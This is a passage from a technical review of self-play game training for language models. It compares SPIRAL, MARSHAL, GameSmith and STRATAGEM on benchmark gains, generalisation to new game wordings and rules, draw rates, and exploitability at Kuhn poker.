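A version trained only on the two competitive games did nearly as well as the generalist in MAD but scored 1.8 points lower in AutoGen, which suggests that training on the cooperative card game Hanabi helped the generalist cooperate. When Yuan and colleagues sorted the generalist's failures on science questions in MAD, they found fewer cases of copies drifting off the task or ignoring one another, and fewer formatting errors and repetitive loops. These are improvements in teamwork, but none of them requires a model to withstand an opponent that looks for its weaknesses.

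### How GameSmith makes new games

SPIRAL and MARSHAL each train on three human-written games. In GameSmith, Li and colleagues automated the writing of games. They start from three templates, based on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. Each template contains fixed code that assigns rewards, reads moves and controls what each player can see. GPT-5 describes a new game in words, then writes only the functions the template lacks, such as those that determine which moves are legal or which hand wins. The resulting games include a poker game in which the card closest to a target value wins and a board game in which completing a line loses.

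Code that runs may still implement the wrong game, so Li and colleagues test it. They replay identical sequences of moves to check that games end, rewards add up to zero and hidden cards stay hidden. A second model, Qwen3-32B, then writes the game from the same description without seeing the first version. They reject the game if the two programs ever disagree about a result.

The researchers tested these checks by planting 30 faults in the original three games, and the checks caught all of them. One fault swapped the winner and loser, and only the comparison with a second program caught it, because the game still ran normally and its rewards still added up to zero. The process produced 26 new games from 80 proposals. These games, the original three and their variants form the training collection.

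### What the GameSmith controls show

The model first learns to imitate games that Qwen3-32B played against itself, including the written reasoning, and then trains by playing against a copy of itself. The controls use the same teacher and the same amount of text but different material. The table gives average scores on 13 benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Imitation: non-game problems | Imitation: SPIRAL's three games | Imitation: GameSmith games | GameSmith imitation, then self-play |
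|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

On Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation accounts for 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained and self-play for 2.4. Most of the imitation gain doesn't depend on the new games, since imitation data from SPIRAL's three games and from the non-game problems each gave about 15 points. Unlike the game data, the non-game data required known answers, which Li and colleagues used to discard wrong solutions. On Mistral, non-game data was clearly better than data from either set of games.

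Another control kept the teacher's moves but deleted its reasoning. Trained this way, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 28.8, far below its starting score. In 99.9% of its benchmark replies, it began its final answer within the first 32 characters. The benefit of imitating games thus comes from the reasoning that accompanies the moves, and learning the moves alone can lower the model's score.

Training on more families of games also raised the average, from 59.1 with four families to 63.5 with 23, when the amount of data was fixed. The self-play gains are less certain, especially the 0.3-point gain on GLM, because Li and colleagues selected a checkpoint from each self-play run but used the final weights of each imitation run.

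### New wordings and new rules

GameSmith has 173 encodings, which change a game's text but not the game itself, for instance by replacing X and O with other marks, turning the board around or renaming the betting moves. It also has 163 variants that change a game's rules or size. Each self-play game uses a newly drawn encoding, so the model can't rely on one wording.

Li and colleagues estimated how much the wording still affected results. For a given game and seat, let $R$ be the reward and $e$ the encoding. Their measure is the variance of the average reward across encodings:

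$$\tau_{\text{enc}}^2=\operatorname{Var}_e\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid e]\big).$$

A player that treats every wording alike has a variance of zero. In a run with Qwen3-4B-Base, the estimated variance fell from 0.70 at step 15 to 0.50 at step 30 and then stayed there. That is still large, since a seat that averaged +0.71 under half of the wordings and −0.71 under the other half would have a variance of 0.50.

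However, this measure comes from self-play, where both copies see the same wording. It detects wordings that favour one seat, but it can miss a wording that makes both copies play equally badly, because each seat's average may stay the same.

Li and colleagues also tested 54 variants that were absent from training, with new encodings, rules or sizes. Against Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the GameSmith model won 42.5% of short series, compared with 33.5% for a model trained by imitation and self-play on SPIRAL's three games. The SPIRAL-trained model lost a quarter of its board games by choosing an occupied cell or writing too long a reply. Training on more games clearly helped with new variants, but the GameSmith model had practised other versions of these games and still lost most of its series.

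Most of that advantage came from imitation. Before self-play, the two models had won 39.7% and 26.7%. Self-play added only 2.8 points to the GameSmith model's result, a gain that could be due to chance over 702 series.

The skills SPIRAL's model learned through self-play also carried over to larger versions of its games, with a five-by-five board, five poker cards or eight goods to trade. Liu and colleagues report an average win rate of 36.1% on these versions, down from 47.1% on the originals. The average for a model trained to imitate game records fell further, from 39.1% to 18.4%. The self-play model's result at tic-tac-toe still fell by about half, from 54.3% to 27.3%.

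These tests don't isolate the effect of wording. GameSmith's published win rates combine new encodings with new rules and sizes, and SPIRAL's larger games change the task. A direct test would keep the model, the game and the opponent the same and change only the prompt. Nagar and Tan's test with a new layout of the tic-tac-toe board came close, but their models had not learned by self-play.

### More draws between copies

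When Li and colleagues continued training on SPIRAL's three games, draws rose from 7% to 13% of games in the first 20 steps to between 25% and 31% in the last 20, depending on the model. On the GameSmith games, draws stayed between about 3% and 15%.

Li and colleagues attribute the rise to models learning to play a small set of games to a draw. Tic-tac-toe is the most likely candidate, since good players always draw it. If each of the three games made up a third of all games played and every draw came from tic-tac-toe, between 75% and 92% of tic-tac-toe games would have been drawn by the end.

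Draws between copies of a model are weak evidence that it plays soundly. Two copies with the same weakness will draw whenever neither finds the move that exploits it. Frequent draws also give the model less to learn from, because the rewards barely vary, so training may never remove a weakness that has survived until then.

### Rewarding reasoning as well as winning

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, try to improve the transfer from games to other tasks. They point out that SPIRAL rewards a win equally whether the model used a rule of thumb about Kings and Queens or a general method such as comparing expected values. Their method changes the credit for a game to

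$$A_{\text{new}}=A_{\text{game}}\,\varphi+0.2\,\psi.$$

Here $A_{\text{game}}$ is the credit SPIRAL assigns based on the game's result. GPT-4 reads the model's reasoning and assigns the other two numbers. The first, $\varphi$, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for abstract, well-structured reasoning. The second, $\psi$, runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the reasoning deepens and adapts during the game.

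This can reward losing play. Suppose a model loses a game and $A_{\text{game}}$ is −1. If GPT-4 gives its reasoning 0.15 for abstraction and 1 for development, the new credit is $-0.15+0.2=+0.05$. Training then makes the losing moves and the reasoning behind them slightly more likely. That may be sensible if the goal is better mathematics, but it weakens the training signal for good play.

With Qwen3-4B-Base, the method raised the score on the AIME 2024 contest from 10% to 20% and on the AMC 2023 contest from 50% to 60%. It also raised the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, by about ten points. Feng and colleagues also trained a SPIRAL model with its official code, and it scored 45% on AMC, below the untrained model. SPIRAL reported a gain of 19 points on the same contest in its own tests. AIME has only 30 problems and AMC only 40, so the differences from the untrained model on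 these contests in Feng and colleagues' tests are two to four problems each.

### The limit set by the base model

A model can also score higher by more consistently giving correct answers that it could already find. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tested this in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* using Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which one model invents programming problems and then solves them. This is self-play in a looser sense, since the model has no opponent in a zero-sum game.

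They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@64 is $1-0.9^{64}$, or about 99.9%. A trained model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both measures. The trained model does much better on a single attempt, even though it can no longer solve half the problems.

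Chae and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in models with three and seven billion weights. The self-play models did better with few attempts and the base models did better with many, though the second difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that self-play is limited to what the base model can already produce, because training can only reinforce solutions that the model sometimes generates. This limit matters in practice because a solution that the model never generates during training earns no reward, but in theory it rules out little, since a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability.

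They also found that the self-play models' word choice became less varied during training. This can help with a mathematics problem that has one right answer, but it can hurt in a game that requires a mixed strategy.

### From better reasoning to robust play

Concentrating on the most likely answer can hurt a player in Kuhn poker. At equilibrium, the second player bluffs with the Jack and calls with the Queen, each a third of the time. If it always chose its most likely move, it would become the cautious player that never bluffs, whose exploitability is 2/9 of a chip per hand.

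Even a milder change can make a sound poker player exploitable. To get reliable answers, benchmark tests often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely words likelier. Liu and colleagues use 0.6 for their benchmarks. If the equilibrium player picked its moves directly at that temperature, it would bluff and call about 24% of the time instead of 33%, and its exploitability would be about 0.06 chips.

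The GameSmith controls show that a model can make a large benchmark gain without practicing against an opponent. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 15.3 points from training on non-game problems, which didn't teach it how often to bluff. It may still have become better at poker, since clear reasoning helps a model avoid blunders, but we can't tell from its benchmark score.

### From robust play to better reasoning

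Robust play also doesn't imply better reasoning. A table of twelve probabilities, one for each situation in Kuhn poker, is enough to play both seats perfectly. No opponent can exploit it, but it can't do arithmetic. A language model could in principle memorize such a table, and the GameSmith control without written reasoning suggests that learning moves this way could lower the model's benchmark scores.

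SPIRAL reports a less extreme example, in which a model trained at poker against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite learned to win most of its games against that opponent while its benchmark average fell from 34.0 to 33.4. Self-play on the same game raised the average to 43.4. A model can therefore get better at beating an opponent without reasoning better elsewhere, although a win rate against one opponent doesn't measure robustness.

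### Studies that measure both

SPAG, SPIRAL, MARSHAL and GameSmith don't report exploitability for any of their models. MARSHAL comes closest to measuring both reasoning and robust play, because Yuan and colleagues tested the same models on benchmarks and against an equilibrium player at Kuhn poker. The table gives each model's average benchmark score when working alone and its average result per hand of poker over both seats, where perfect play would earn zero.

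| Model | Benchmark average | Chips per hand at Kuhn poker |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 60.74 | −0.145 |
| SPIRAL model | 63.75 | −0.225 |
| Tic-tac-toe specialist | 63.54 | −0.131 |
| Generalist | 62.79 | −0.128 |
| Hanabi specialist | 62.05 | −0.127 |
| Kuhn poker specialist | 61.38 | −0.105 |

The SPIRAL model had the highest benchmark average and lost the most at poker. Among the trained models, the Kuhn poker specialist had the lowest benchmark average and lost the least. The table therefore doesn't support the idea that reasoning scores and poker play improve together. It also doesn't show that better reasoning harms play, because the poker results have a margin of error of about 0.06 chips and the SPIRAL model may have struggled with unfamiliar prompts. The losses are also only lower bounds on exploitability.

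In other comparisons, reasoning and ordinary playing strength rise together. GameSmith's imitation model beat the model trained on SPIRAL's three games both on the benchmarks and in the held-out variants. SPIRAL's self-play model also beat its imitation model on both. Some connection is likely, because a model that reasons clearly and follows instructions should make fewer illegal moves and blunders. That connection has not been tested against opponents that look for weaknesses.

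GameSmith's imitation models would suit such a test because they share a teacher and a training budget but learned from different data. Researchers could measure each model's exploitability at Kuhn poker and compare it with the model's benchmark scores. If the model trained on non-game problems also became harder to exploit, that would be good evidence that better reasoning itself makes play more robust. To test whether more robust play improves reasoning, researchers could train a model to reduce its exploitability, as Nie and colleagues did with tables of payoffs, and see whether its mathematics improved more than that of a control model with equally long reasoning and equally clean answers.
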